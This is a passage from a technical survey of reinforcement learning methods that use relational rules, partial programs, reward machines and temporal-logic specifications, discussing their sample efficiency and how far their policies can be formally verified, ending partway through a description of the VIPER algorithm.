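Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that people can read as logical rules. A rule, or clause, has the form "do this if these conditions hold", such as "move X to the floor if X is on Y and nothing is on X". The program lists every clause that fits a template and gives each one a weight, so that the weights of all the candidates for one rule add up to 1. Facts have a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The program applies all the candidate clauses at once, each in proportion to its weight. If two clauses support the same conclusion with confidences a and b, the combined confidence is a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.8. After several rounds of deduction, the confidence in each action determines how often the agent takes it. Because every step is smooth, gradient descent can raise the weights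 of the clauses that lead to reward.

The difficulty is the number of candidate rules. Suppose a rule for moving X onto Y has two conditions and may mention one further object, Z. The vocabulary for stacking blocks contains one relation between two objects ("on") and two properties of single objects ("top" and "is the floor"). With three variables, there are nine ways to fill in "on" and three ways to fill in each property, which gives 15 possible conditions and 105 pairs. The learner also invents four auxiliary concepts, two relations and two properties, which raises the number of conditions to 39 and the number of pairs to 741. There would be 82,251 candidate rules with four conditions.

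An earlier method gave a weight to each combination of clauses. For a concept defined by two clauses, each with 741 candidates, this would require about 549,000 weights. Jiang and Luo gave each clause its own weight, which requires 1,482. All their experiments used less than 10 gigabytes of memory.

*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* compares its logic policy with a small neural network on stacking blocks and on a grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. On the grid, the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 0.02 points for each step, and loses 1 point for falling off the cliff. In the windy version, wind has a 10% chance of blowing the agent downwards at each step. The table gives the average returns.

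| Task | Logic policy | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack 4 blocks (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Stack 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Cliff (training) | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Cliff, new start at top left | 0.749 | −0.980 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff (training) | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff, new start at top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Windy cliff, 7 × 7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

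On the training tasks, the loss from using rules was small. In stacking, a difference of 0.03 equals one and a half extra moves. The rules also worked with more blocks, whereas the network never finished the larger stacking tasks.

The setup of the comparison favours the rules, though. Training on each task always began from the same position, so without wind the network could succeed by memorising one route. It also had separate inputs for each numbered block, and the inputs for blocks five to seven were never active in training, whereas the logic learner received relations that apply to any block. In the windy version, gusts carried the agent to other parts of the grid during training, and the network beat the logic policy from all three new starting positions, but it still failed on larger grids. This suggests that the network failed partly because its training lacked variety.

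The policy learned for stacking amounts to "move a free block from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high". Jiang and Luo noticed that it specifies no move when every block is on the floor, which is how the training task begins, so the agent then moves at random. An advantage of readable rules is that anyone trying to prove that the policy always builds a stack would find this gap at the first step. But the final weight of the rule for moving blocks was 0.903 rather than 1, so a proof about the rule as written would not cover the agent. A developer could round every weight to 0 or 1 and verify the rounded policy, but would then have to measure its return again.

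### Smaller searches and mixed policies

Later systems reduced the number of weights or the number of candidates. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) attaches weights to predicates, the relations and properties from which rules are built, instead of to whole rules. In the stacking example, choosing each of the two conditions separately would take 78 weights instead of 741. Zimmer and colleagues report excellent performance and much better scaling, especially after training.

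*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained neural network to choose the candidate rules. Its system, NUDGE, starts with very general rules and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it keeps only the rules whose choices best match those of the network. If it kept ten rules per stage in the stacking example, it would score at most 1,209 candidates to reach four conditions, instead of 82,251. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights of the surviving rules. One possible rule in a game with a locked door is "go right if you do not have the key and the key is to your right".

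Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on two Atari games and three environments they designed to require relational reasoning. They report that it is competitive with or outperforms purely neural agents, and that it handles new starting states and different numbers of objects. NUDGE does not save samples overall, because it takes samples to train a neural network that performs well and then more to tune the rules. It might still be worthwhile for a developer who already has a good network and wants a policy to verify.

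*BlendRL* (2024) describes a system that trains a neural policy and a logical policy together and mixes their decisions. The neural policy handles fast reactions, and the logical policy handles planning. In tests on three Atari games, the system outperformed both neural agents and earlier combinations of networks and logic, and was robust to changes in the games. But a proof about the logical policy's rules would not cover the actions that the neural policy chooses. Those actions may matter most if the specification concerns collisions, for example.

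### Advice from a person

Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, use a person's advice instead of a neural guide. Their system, RAEL, uses ready-made software to extract objects from the screen, then learns relational trees that estimate the value of each action, as Dzeroski et al. did in the blocks world. After each round of training, RAEL shows the person the state in which its choice of action is least certain. The person names the best action and can also say which facts make it the best.

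In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the state might include two divers to rescue and low oxygen. If the person advises moving up and marks "oxygen is low" as the reason, RAEL can apply the advice whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. Without the reason, RAEL can apply the advice only in states with the same full description.

Golivand and colleagues compared RAEL with other agents after 300,000 training steps. They allowed three pieces of advice in Kangaroo, a game about climbing ladders, and five in Seaquest.

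| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using pixels | 0 | 0 |
| NUDGE | 0 | 20 |
| BlendRL | 0 | 0 |
| RAEL, with advised actions | 51 | 40 |
| RAEL, with advised actions and reasons | 55 | 110 |

RAEL learned much faster at the start, but the table does not show which agent would eventually perform best. Golivand and colleagues note that agents relying mainly on neural networks typically need millions of steps. They simplified the games by removing threats such as thrown coconuts and missiles.

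Both RAEL scores include human advice, and five answers can replace a lot of experience. "Go up when oxygen is low" may be the fact that an unaided learner needs the most samples to discover. The advice also requires a person who is available between rounds of training and understands the system's vocabulary. For a fair comparison, NUDGE and BlendRL should start with the same facts, written as rules. In Golivand and colleagues' learning curves, RAEL earned less without advice than with it in both games, so the object representation explains only part of the result.

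Bad advice can make an agent perform worse than it would with no advice. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the agent learned nearly optimal policies unaided. When Golivand and colleagues gave it the rule "on a ladder, go up" in advance and raised the estimated value of that action, the agent learned to climb down ladders so that it could climb up again.

The RAEL experiments also measured how well the learned policies followed a set of sensible rules written by the language model GPT-5. Advice with reasons raised the score from 25% to 100% in Kangaroo with one enemy, and from 21% to 75% in Seaquest. Like verification, this measurement compares a policy with a list of requirements, but the score does not prove that the policy follows the rules in every state. RAEL also treats advice as a preference it may ignore, so the advice about oxygen does not guarantee that the submarine will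 surface in time.

### Who supplies the objects and relations

When an object-based agent beats a pixel-based one, the reason may be its object input rather than its learning method. Stella and Loguinov (2024), in *QORA*, separate these explanations by comparing their learner with neural networks, including an attention module, that also receive objects. Like DOORMAX, QORA learns to predict the effects of actions. DOORMAX needs a designer to supply relations such as "touches a wall to the north", whereas QORA constructs its own from the positions and colours of objects. It starts with simple conditions, keeps those that predict best and combines them into longer ones.

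One test world contains walls and coloured doors, and the player can change colour. The correct rule is that the player moves right unless the next cell contains a wall or a door of a different colour. Even an 8 × 8 grid has trillions of combinations of states and actions. QORA reached perfect predictive accuracy in its test worlds with almost 10,000 times fewer observations than a neural baseline. Since the neural networks also worked with objects, this is good evidence that searching for short rules can reduce the number of observations needed. But Stella and Loguinov designed the test worlds, and short rules of the kind QORA searches for describe those worlds exactly.

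Even with the same objects, the choice of relations can make a large difference. In *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, Puebla and Doumas (2022) trained relational trees to play Breakout, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. They described each state by four comparisons, such as whether the paddle is to the left of the ball, level with it or to the right. One version of the learner could split states three ways on a comparison, while the other was limited to yes-or-no tests, such as whether the paddle is to the right of the ball. After 2 million training steps, eight out of ten runs of the three-way version averaged more than 50 points, compared with three out of ten for the yes-or-no version.

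Four comparisons with three outcomes each give only 81 combinations, so a verifier could check all of them and prove, for example, that the paddle always moves towards the ball. That would not prove that the paddle never misses, because the relations that make the proof easy leave out the ball's speed and treat a paddle within six pixels of the ball as level with it.

### World models written by language models

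A world model predicts what each action will do, so that an agent can plan before it acts. WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write the world model as a Python program and correct it as the agent gains experience. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the agent then needs fewer samples and can move to a new environment by editing the program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that planning takes little compute, because the agent only runs the Python code and does not call the language model again.

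These methods save samples, but the language model uses computation to write and correct the program. One early method, in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), searches through many drafts and tests each one against recorded experience. This uses more language-model computation but no extra steps in the environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) warns that such methods often need substantial computation, because agents write, revise and run the programs repeatedly.

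The cost is now tiny for simple games. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and a standard search algorithm used them to choose moves. In Connect Four, this combination won 29–1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. The study's language-model calls cost about $2 in total. But the model was given the rules and some sample games, and it had very likely seen programs for both games in its training data, so this figure does not show how much it would cost to learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it.

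The programs in this study predicted every tested transition correctly, but this is weaker evidence than a proof. If a program makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen transitions, its error rate on similar transitions is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a Connect Four game of 42 moves could have a 12% chance of containing an error. A planner also examines many positions that never occur in the sample games. If the program wrongly treats one of them as a win, the planner will try to reach it. The study distinguishes accurate prediction from adequate play and concludes that a model can pass verification and still lose.

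For a small game such as tic-tac-toe, a computer could check the program completely by comparing it with the official rules in all 5,478 reachable positions. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, so a complete check would require far more computation or a proof about the code itself. In an unfamiliar environment, there are no known rules to compare the program with, because the world model is meant to discover them. A prover could then show only that a plan is safe on the assumption that the program is correct.

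Researchers describe these programs as verifiable in this conditional sense. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists verifiability as an advantage because a planner can use the program to avoid illegal moves, but only if the program is correct. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains small language models to write game programs, which reduces the computation required. It likewise assumes that a program that runs can be used for planning at once, but that strong play also requires correct rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) states that executable world models make formal verification possible, which is true of the format but is not a report of a completed proof.

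Scale is another difficulty. *PoE-World* (2025) reports that methods like WorldCoder struggle beyond simple grid worlds because they search for one large program that describes everything. PoE-World instead uses many small programs, each describing one regularity. It multiplies their predictions, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one program gives a ball a 90% chance of continuing to the right and a 10% chance of bouncing, while another gives 20% and 80%. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the combined prediction is 69% and 31%. This approach produced useful models of complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from a brief demonstration. The demonstration is another form of supplied knowledge, and the system leaves the difficult problem of planning to other methods.

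The programs' probabilities are multiplied, so if one program gives an event a probability of exactly zero, the combined probability is zero whatever the others predict. A prover could therefore rule out an event in the model by examining a single short program. But if that program assigns the zero by mistake, the model rules out something that can really happen.

More recent systems apply the idea to richer worlds by keeping only part of the model as code. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains a program that controls how a visual world changes, and a neural network turns the program's state into video. People can inspect and test the program, but a proof about it would not cover the video. An agent that acts on the video could therefore respond to an object that the network drew in the wrong place.

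### Checking whole classes of states at once

None of the works above reports a formal proof about an agent or a learned world model. Their experiments measure how relational structure affects efficiency, but not the additional resources needed to verify the result. Yang, Raskin and De Raedt (2021), in *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs*, did formally verify properties, but only of hand-written models.

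A model checker is a program that checks whether a property holds in a model. Ordinary model checkers ground the model first, treating every arrangement of named objects as a separate state. Yang and colleagues' checker, pCTL-REBEL, is "lifted", which means it handles all the states that fit a relational description as a single group.

Suppose each attempt to move a block succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing. The checker computes the highest possible probability of getting block a onto block b within two steps by working backwards from the goal.

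| Situation | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is on b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a can move straight onto b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| One other move has to come first | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.99 is 0.9 for success at the first attempt plus 0.1 × 0.9 for success at the second. The 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9, because both moves have to succeed. These four rows cover every arrangement of any number of blocks, including all 59 million arrangements of ten.

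Yang and colleagues compared pCTL-REBEL, the lifted checker, with two established checkers, PRISM and Storm. Each program had 30 minutes to check whether some policy can put block a on block b within ten steps with probability at least 0.5. PRISM handled up to eight blocks, Storm nine, and pCTL-REBEL 15, which can be arranged in about 66 trillion ways. pCTL-REBEL also checked the property for an infinite supply of blocks in 226 seconds. For infinite models, the guarantee requires a limit on how many blocks can be present at once.

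The method works well only when objects are interchangeable. In a delivery task where trucks could drive between any two cities, one check took 0.7 seconds. When Yang and colleagues added a road map that allowed trucks to drive only between certain cities, the checker could handle at most eight cities in 30 minutes. Each city now had its own connections, so the checker could no longer treat the cities alike. A relational learner has the same problem when one machine in a network is older than the rest. Interchangeable objects reduce both the samples needed for learning and the computation needed for proof, but a task with many exceptions can lose both benefits.

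The guarantee also covers only properties with a time limit. For a property such as "an accident eventually happens", the checker repeats its calculation until the probabilities almost stop changing, and it can stop too early. If the risk is 0.1% per step and the checker stops when the change is below 1%, it may report a risk of 0.1% even though an accident is certain in the long run. Yang and colleagues report that the approximation is precise in practice, but a safety case would need a time limit or a better stopping rule.

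Finally, the checker calculates what the best policy could achieve, not what a particular agent will do. For a goal, this shows only that some policy can reach it. For a danger, it can set a limit that applies to every policy. If the model is accurate and no policy can cause an accident within 100 steps with a probability above 1%, then no learned policy can either, even a huge neural network. In most tasks, though, some policy can cause an accident, as the ring robot can always walk into a meeting. The developer then has to restrict the agent's actions or check the agent's own policy. If that policy is readable, one could add its rules to the model so that only the actions it chooses remain, but an attention network like Zambaldi and colleagues' has no short list of rules to add.

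## Partial programs and tasks specified in logic

A designer can restrict an agent's actions by writing part of its program and leaving the rest to learning. Any property that follows from the fixed part alone then holds for every policy the agent could learn. A designer can also leave the actions unrestricted and write the task in a formal language, so that training and verification use the same specification. Both methods can reduce the number of samples needed for training. But a partial program can exclude the best policy, and for some specifications no number of samples is enough to guarantee a good policy.

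### Hierarchies of abstract machines

Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, build partial programs out of simple machines with four kinds of state. An action state makes the agent act, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the caller. A choice state lists several possible next steps, and the agent learns which to take. For example, the machine "repeatedly choose right or down" excludes every policy that chooses up or left.

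Parr and Russell tested the method in a maze of hallways with obstacles, which had about 3,600 states. At each intersection, their program lets the agent choose a direction. Other machines then take it along the hallway, and at each obstacle the agent chooses between backing away and following the wall. The agent therefore has to learn only which hallways to take and how to deal with each obstacle.

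A state of the combined system consists of a position in the maze and a position in the program. In most of these states the program allows only one action, so there is nothing to learn. Parr and Russell proved that one can delete all such states, keeping only the choice points, and the best policy for this smaller problem will still be the best one the program allows for the original task.

When the maze was known in advance, a standard planning method took 4,544 seconds without the program and 185 seconds with it, plus 866 seconds to construct the smaller problem. When the agent had to learn by trial and error, ordinary Q-learning needed 9 million steps to reach the level that a version updating its table only at choice points reached in 270,000. Even after 20 million steps, ordinary Q-learning did not do as well as that version.

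Parr and Russell attribute the speedup to the knowledge in the program. The designer told the agent that the maze is made of hallways and how to get around obstacles. The program also used two sensors, one for adjacent obstacles and one for intersections and the ends of hallways. Ordinary Q-learning had to find a single distant reward without this help.

The program makes some proofs very short, but they are about the agent's choices, not necessarily its movements. In this maze, each move has a 20% chance of going sideways. An agent that runs "repeatedly choose right or down" never chooses up, but it can still slip upwards when it tries to go right.

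### What a partial program can cost

A small grid shows how much reward a program can lose. It has six rows and four columns. A wall between the second and third columns has doors in rows 1, 3 and 6, counting from the top. A robot starts in row 4 of the first column and has to reach row 2 of the last column. The robot loses one point for each move, and every move succeeds.

The middle door was locked when the designer wrote the program, so the program has two subtasks: leave the left-hand room by the top or bottom door, then go to the goal. The middle door is now open, but the program still doesn't allow the robot to use it.

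| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Top | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Bottom | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy the program allows earns more. Here that policy uses the top door and takes seven moves, two more than the best policy overall. The two extra moves are approximation error, so more training will not remove them.

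A policy is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of any subtasks it calls. The bottom door is the quickest way out of the room, taking four moves instead of five. The recursively optimal policy therefore uses that door and takes nine moves in total, which loses another two points.

If the specification forbids the middle door, the program itself loses no efficiency, because every policy that meets the specification takes at least seven moves. The proof is also easy, since the program never lets the robot step through that door.

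Recursive optimality can save samples because the robot can learn each subtask once and reuse it. The left-hand room has 12 cells, so a table for leaving it needs 48 values, one for each of four moves in each cell. If the goal could be in any of the 12 cells on the right, a learner that has to find the best door for each goal might need 12 such tables, or 576 values.

The designer can correct the choice of door by adding a pseudo-reward, an extra reward for finishing a subtask in a particular place. With pseudo-rewards of −2 at the top door and −5 at the bottom, the totals are −7 and −9, so the robot picks the top door. But the designer then has to know how far each door is from the goal, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

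### MAXQ

The definitions of the two kinds of optimality come from Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, which also has a two-room maze much like this grid. In MAXQ, the designer lists the subtasks, when each one ends, and which actions or other subtasks each can use. For the Taxi task described earlier, the subtasks are to fetch the passenger, deliver the passenger and drive to a given place. The agent learns a recursively optimal policy.

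MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask and a is the action or smaller subtask it uses next. V is the expected reward while a runs, and C is the expected reward for completing i afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, each action has a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. Fetching the passenger takes two actions, so V is −2. Delivery takes another eight, so C is 20 − 8 = 12, and the total value is 10.

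The split helps because each part can ignore much of the state, which is called state abstraction. The best route to a given place, for example, does not depend on whether the passenger is in the taxi. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values for this task. MAXQ would store 14,000 if every subtask used the full state, but it needs only 632 with state abstraction.

Dietterich compared the learners on a harder version of Taxi, in which the taxi sometimes slips sideways and the passenger sometimes changes destination just after pickup. Without state abstraction, MAXQ learned more slowly than Q-learning. With state abstraction, MAXQ needed about half as many steps as Q-learning to reach the best performance its hierarchy allowed. A second test used a 10 × 10 grid with random starts and goals. The table compares these results with those from Parr and Russell's maze.

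| Task | Steps with structure | Steps for Q-learning to reach a similar level | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, abstract machines | 270,000 | 9 million | Q-learning still behind after 20 million steps |
| Harder Taxi, MAXQ | About 40,000 | About 80,000 | Q-learning better |
| 10 × 10 grid, MAXQ | About a third of Q-learning's | Not stated | Q-learning better, by at least one move per trip |

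Q-learning eventually outperformed MAXQ on the harder Taxi task because MAXQ's taxi finished driving to the old destination before responding to the new one. Dietterich removed this loss by gradually letting the agent reconsider its whole plan after every step. The agent then reached optimal performance without extra exploration. But a proof that relied on each subtask running to completion would no longer apply.

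The savings from state abstraction also depend on the task. If the taxi can run out of fuel and incur a penalty, the value of driving depends on the fuel level. With ten fuel levels, the 400 values for driving become 4,000. To avoid this, Dietterich has the designer assign the penalty to the top-level task, which decides when to refuel. In Parr and Russell's maze, the learner could ignore almost nothing about the state, and MAXQ stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for Q-learning and 4,300 for the abstract machines.

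Dietterich also found it easy to make mistakes when defining subtasks. In the grid above, suppose the designer ends the second subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. A robot that has just come through the top door is two moves from the goal but only one move from leaving again. It would go back and forth through the door forever, even though each subtask's policy is optimal. A verifier can find this kind of error more easily because the program is so short, but the designer still has to fix it and retrain the agent.

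### ALisp

*Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Andre and Russell, adds parameters, memory, interrupts and other features of ordinary programming languages to abstract machines. Its example is a task with 38,400 states, in which a robot delivers mail, patrols a building, charges its battery and cleans its camera lens. With these features, the behaviour took nine machines to describe instead of 63, because one routine could cover every direction of travel and one interrupt could handle a dirty lens at any time. The program reduced the number of values to learn from 307,200 to 15,800, and the robot learned far faster than with ordinary Q-learning. An equivalent program in the old language would have given the same speedup, so the new features make the program easier to design but don't reduce the number of samples needed for learning.

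One result shows why a verifier should not rely on the names of routines. The program had the robot patrol four places when there was no mail, using a routine called Nav to travel to each. The robot earned more by waiting in the mail room, because deliveries then started sooner, so it learned to make choices inside Nav that kept it there. A proof based on the assumption that every call to Nav reaches its destination would have been wrong. When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent this, Nav worked as intended, but the robot earned less.

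Their next language, ALisp, is essentially the programming language Lisp with choices left open. In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) showed how each routine can ignore irrelevant parts of the state without giving up hierarchical optimality. Ignoring them led to faster learning and better policies on two variants of Taxi. In the grid example, a hierarchically optimal learner would choose the top door over the bottom one but still couldn't use the middle one.

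The stated aim of ALisp's code repository, *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, is to make reinforcement learning more efficient. The theorems about abstract machines and MAXQ also concern optimality and convergence, not safety.

### Reward machines

In most applications, people write the reward function as a program, but the agent receives only the numbers the program produces. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose giving the agent access to the program as well. They write it as a reward machine, an automaton with few states that tracks progress on the task.

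In the definition from *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), the designer supplies a list of events, such as "entered the break room", and a way to detect them. After each step, the detected events determine the machine's next state. Each machine state has its own reward function, so the same step can earn different rewards at different stages of the task.

Suppose the ring robot has to fetch coffee from the break room and take it to the second office. The machine has three states: "fetch", "deliver" and "done". If the robot moves from the conference room to the second office while the machine is in "fetch", the move earns nothing and the machine stays in "fetch". If the machine is in "deliver", the same move earns one point and the machine changes to "done".

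A simple learner would update its estimates only for the stage it is in. But the machine specifies what the step would have earned at every stage, so the agent can update them all. For each machine state u, it calculates the reward r and the next machine state u′ and applies the Q-learning rule:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α (r + γ max q(s′, u′, b) − q(s, u, a))

The robot can therefore learn that taking coffee to the second office earns a point before it has ever found any coffee. In a task with 20 unfinished stages, each step in the environment gives 20 updates, which takes more computation but no more samples. Toro Icarte and Klassen report that using the structure of the reward in this and other ways improved sample efficiency and the final policies, in tasks with small tables of states and in continuous ones.

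These updates are valid only if the environment state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the robot moves more slowly when carrying coffee but the state does not record whether it is carrying any, steps taken without coffee give wrong estimates for the delivery stage.

The machine and the event detectors are also knowledge supplied to the agent. The agent can instead learn the machine from experience, but this takes additional samples. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the case where the detectors make mistakes. A learned machine may help training, but it cannot serve as a specification until someone has checked it, because it reproduces any mistakes in the rewards.

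### From temporal logic to rewards

A designer can also write the task in linear temporal logic (LTL) and have a program convert it into an automaton. LTL has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", which can be combined. For example, "eventually always upright" describes a pendulum that has to swing up and then stay up. Model checkers also use LTL, and researchers use it to define shields.

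Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019), in *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, run such an automaton alongside the agent and reward the agent when the automaton reaches states that count towards satisfying the formula. The agent does not need a model of the environment. They report that their method took about a tenth as many iterations as existing methods, most of which learn a model first. This compares two ways of learning from a formula, so it does not measure how many samples the formula itself saves. The standard conversion can also produce a very large automaton, with a size that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case.

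Hasanbeig and colleagues show that, in tasks with finitely many states, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. However, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* lists their method among those whose rewards exactly match the formula only as some parameter approaches a limit.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how rewards and formulas can conflict. The specification is "eventually reach the goal", and the agent can take a shortcut or a slow route. The shortcut reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. The slow route reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step and never fails, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1 and is the better choice under the specification.

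Suppose the agent earns one point for every step it spends at the goal, with discount factor γ. The shortcut is worth more whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 1% for γ = 0.99. A discount factor closer to 1 lowers the threshold, but there is always some smaller ε for which the agent would take the shortcut. The designer does not know ε, so no choice of γ is safe for every environment.

### Why no number of samples is enough

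Changing the learning algorithm does not solve the problem. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a PAC guarantee is possible for an LTL formula only if the formula is finitary, meaning that after some fixed number of steps H one can always tell whether a run satisfies it. "The light is on for the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" is not, because a run that has not reached the goal may still do so later.

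The proof uses two nearly identical environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state and has two buttons, A and B. Each press leaves the agent where it is with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, in the first environment, A leads to the goal and B leads to a dead end. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The specification is "eventually reach the goal". An agent that keeps pressing the correct button satisfies it with probability 1, however small p is.

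1. As long as every press leaves the agent in the waiting state, the data look the same in both environments.
2. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both.
3. A learner that has seen nothing happen therefore has at least a 50% chance of choosing a bad policy in one of the environments.
4. The chance of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)^N. To keep the probability of failure below δ, the learner needs (1 − p)^N/2 ≤ δ, which means

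N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 presses if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. A PAC guarantee has to give a sufficient number of samples that depends only on the size of the task and the required accuracy. Both are the same in all three cases, but the necessary number of samples grows without limit as p falls.

Yang, Littman and Carbin extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary, including safety requirements such as "never reach the dead end". The result holds even if the learner has a simulator it can start in any state. They tested several published algorithms and found, as expected, that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that allowing more than a polynomial number of samples does not help, because no finite number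 works for every p.

The theorem concerns learning in an unknown environment. If the environment is known, a model checker can still prove properties that have no time limit. The ring robot also avoids the problem because each of its runs ends after ten steps, which makes its specification finitary.

### Ways around the result

The simplest solution is a time limit, so that the specification covers only the first H steps. The agent can then receive one point at the end of each run that satisfies the specification, and ordinary PAC algorithms apply. In the two-button example, if p is one in a million and H is 1,000, even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 0.1% of runs. Every policy is therefore within 0.001 of the best, and the learner does not need to tell the buttons apart.

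But the guarantee holds only up to the time limit. If the specification is "never reach the dead end", a robot that presses the wrong button once a second has only a 0.1% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, but is almost certain to fail within a year, or 31.5 million steps.

Discounted versions of LTL give less weight to distant events. In geometric LTL, each "always" or "eventually" applies for a random length of time instead of forever. Discounting allows direct conversion into rewards, but it changes the specification. The agent might again prefer the shortcut with a 50% chance of success, and a proof about the discounted formula would not rule this out.

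Another option is to assume a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, the formula above requires at least 230 presses for δ = 0.05, and algorithms exist that achieve a PAC guarantee under this assumption. The guarantee no longer holds if the bound is wrong. If p is 0.0001, the learner has a 98% chance of never seeing the transition in 230 presses. Such rare transitions are often the ones that matter for safety, and a designer may have no data to estimate their probabilities.

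Other kinds of advance knowledge also make a guarantee possible, such as knowing which transitions can occur or how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. An algorithm can also run for a fixed time and then report a bound on how far its policy is from optimal. In the worst case that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Learning from finite specifications

Jothimurugan, Alur and colleagues conclude that specifications with a time limit are often enough in practice. Learning from them can still take many samples. An agent rewarded only at the end of a successful run may explore for a long time before it first succeeds. An agent that learns a sequence of subtasks can also choose an easy first subtask that makes the next one impossible.

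The DiRL algorithm uses the structure of the specification to avoid both problems. In one example, a warehouse robot has to visit either of two corners and then go to a target, avoiding obstacles throughout. DiRL turns this into a graph whose points are regions of the warehouse and whose edges are subtasks, such as "go from the start to the first corner without hitting anything". It trains a policy for each edge, estimates how often that policy succeeds, and looks for the path with the highest product of success rates.

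Suppose the robot reaches the first corner 90% of the time and gets from there to the target 90% of the time, so its chance of success by that route is 81%. It reaches the second corner 99% of the time, but there is no direct way from there to the target, so its chance of success by that route is zero. An agent that considered only the first subtask would choose the second corner, while DiRL chooses the first.

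DiRL does not guarantee an optimal policy. One reason, as in the grid with three doors, is that the policy for an edge may reach its region at a point from which the next subtask is difficult. DiRL outperformed earlier approaches on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up and places objects, using fewer than 400,000 samples. Jothimurugan and colleagues also compared it with learners based on reward machines. Those tests, set in the warehouse, ran to about 4 million samples for the simplest specification and 17 million for the most complex.

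DiRL's success rates are estimates from test runs, not proofs. Jothimurugan and colleagues treat the verification of trained policies as a separate problem.

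## Policies written as decision trees or programs

Specification-guided learners such as DiRL still produce neural networks, which are hard to verify. A designer can instead require the finished policy to have a form that existing tools can check, such as a decision tree or a short program. The logic policies described earlier, which are defined over objects, are one example. Most other work uses numerical states, such as positions and speeds.

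### Why trees are easy to check and hard to train

A decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold, such as whether the speed is above 3, until it reaches a leaf, which gives an action. The states that reach a given leaf therefore form a box in the space of states. To prove that a tree never brakes at speeds below 3, a checker confirms that the box for each "brake" leaf contains no state with a speed below 3. The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. In a common type of neural network, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input, so each added unit can double the number of combinations to check.

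The sharp boundaries help the checker, but they make gradient-based training difficult. If a threshold moves from 3 to 3.01, the action changes only for speeds between those two values. It stays the same for nearly every state in the data, so the gradient there is zero. The choice of which feature to compare is also discrete. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) add in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that changing a question at the top of the tree can send many states down different paths, which makes training unstable.

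### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid the gradient problem by training a neural network first and then fitting a tree that imitates it. Their algorithm, VIPER, has five steps:

1. Train a neural network, the teacher, by reinforcement learning. Keep its estimates Q(s, a) of the reward that follows each action.
2. Run the current policy (the teacher in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the states it visits. Label each state with the action the teacher would take.
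3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds, then draw a training set in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard method that chooses one split at a time.
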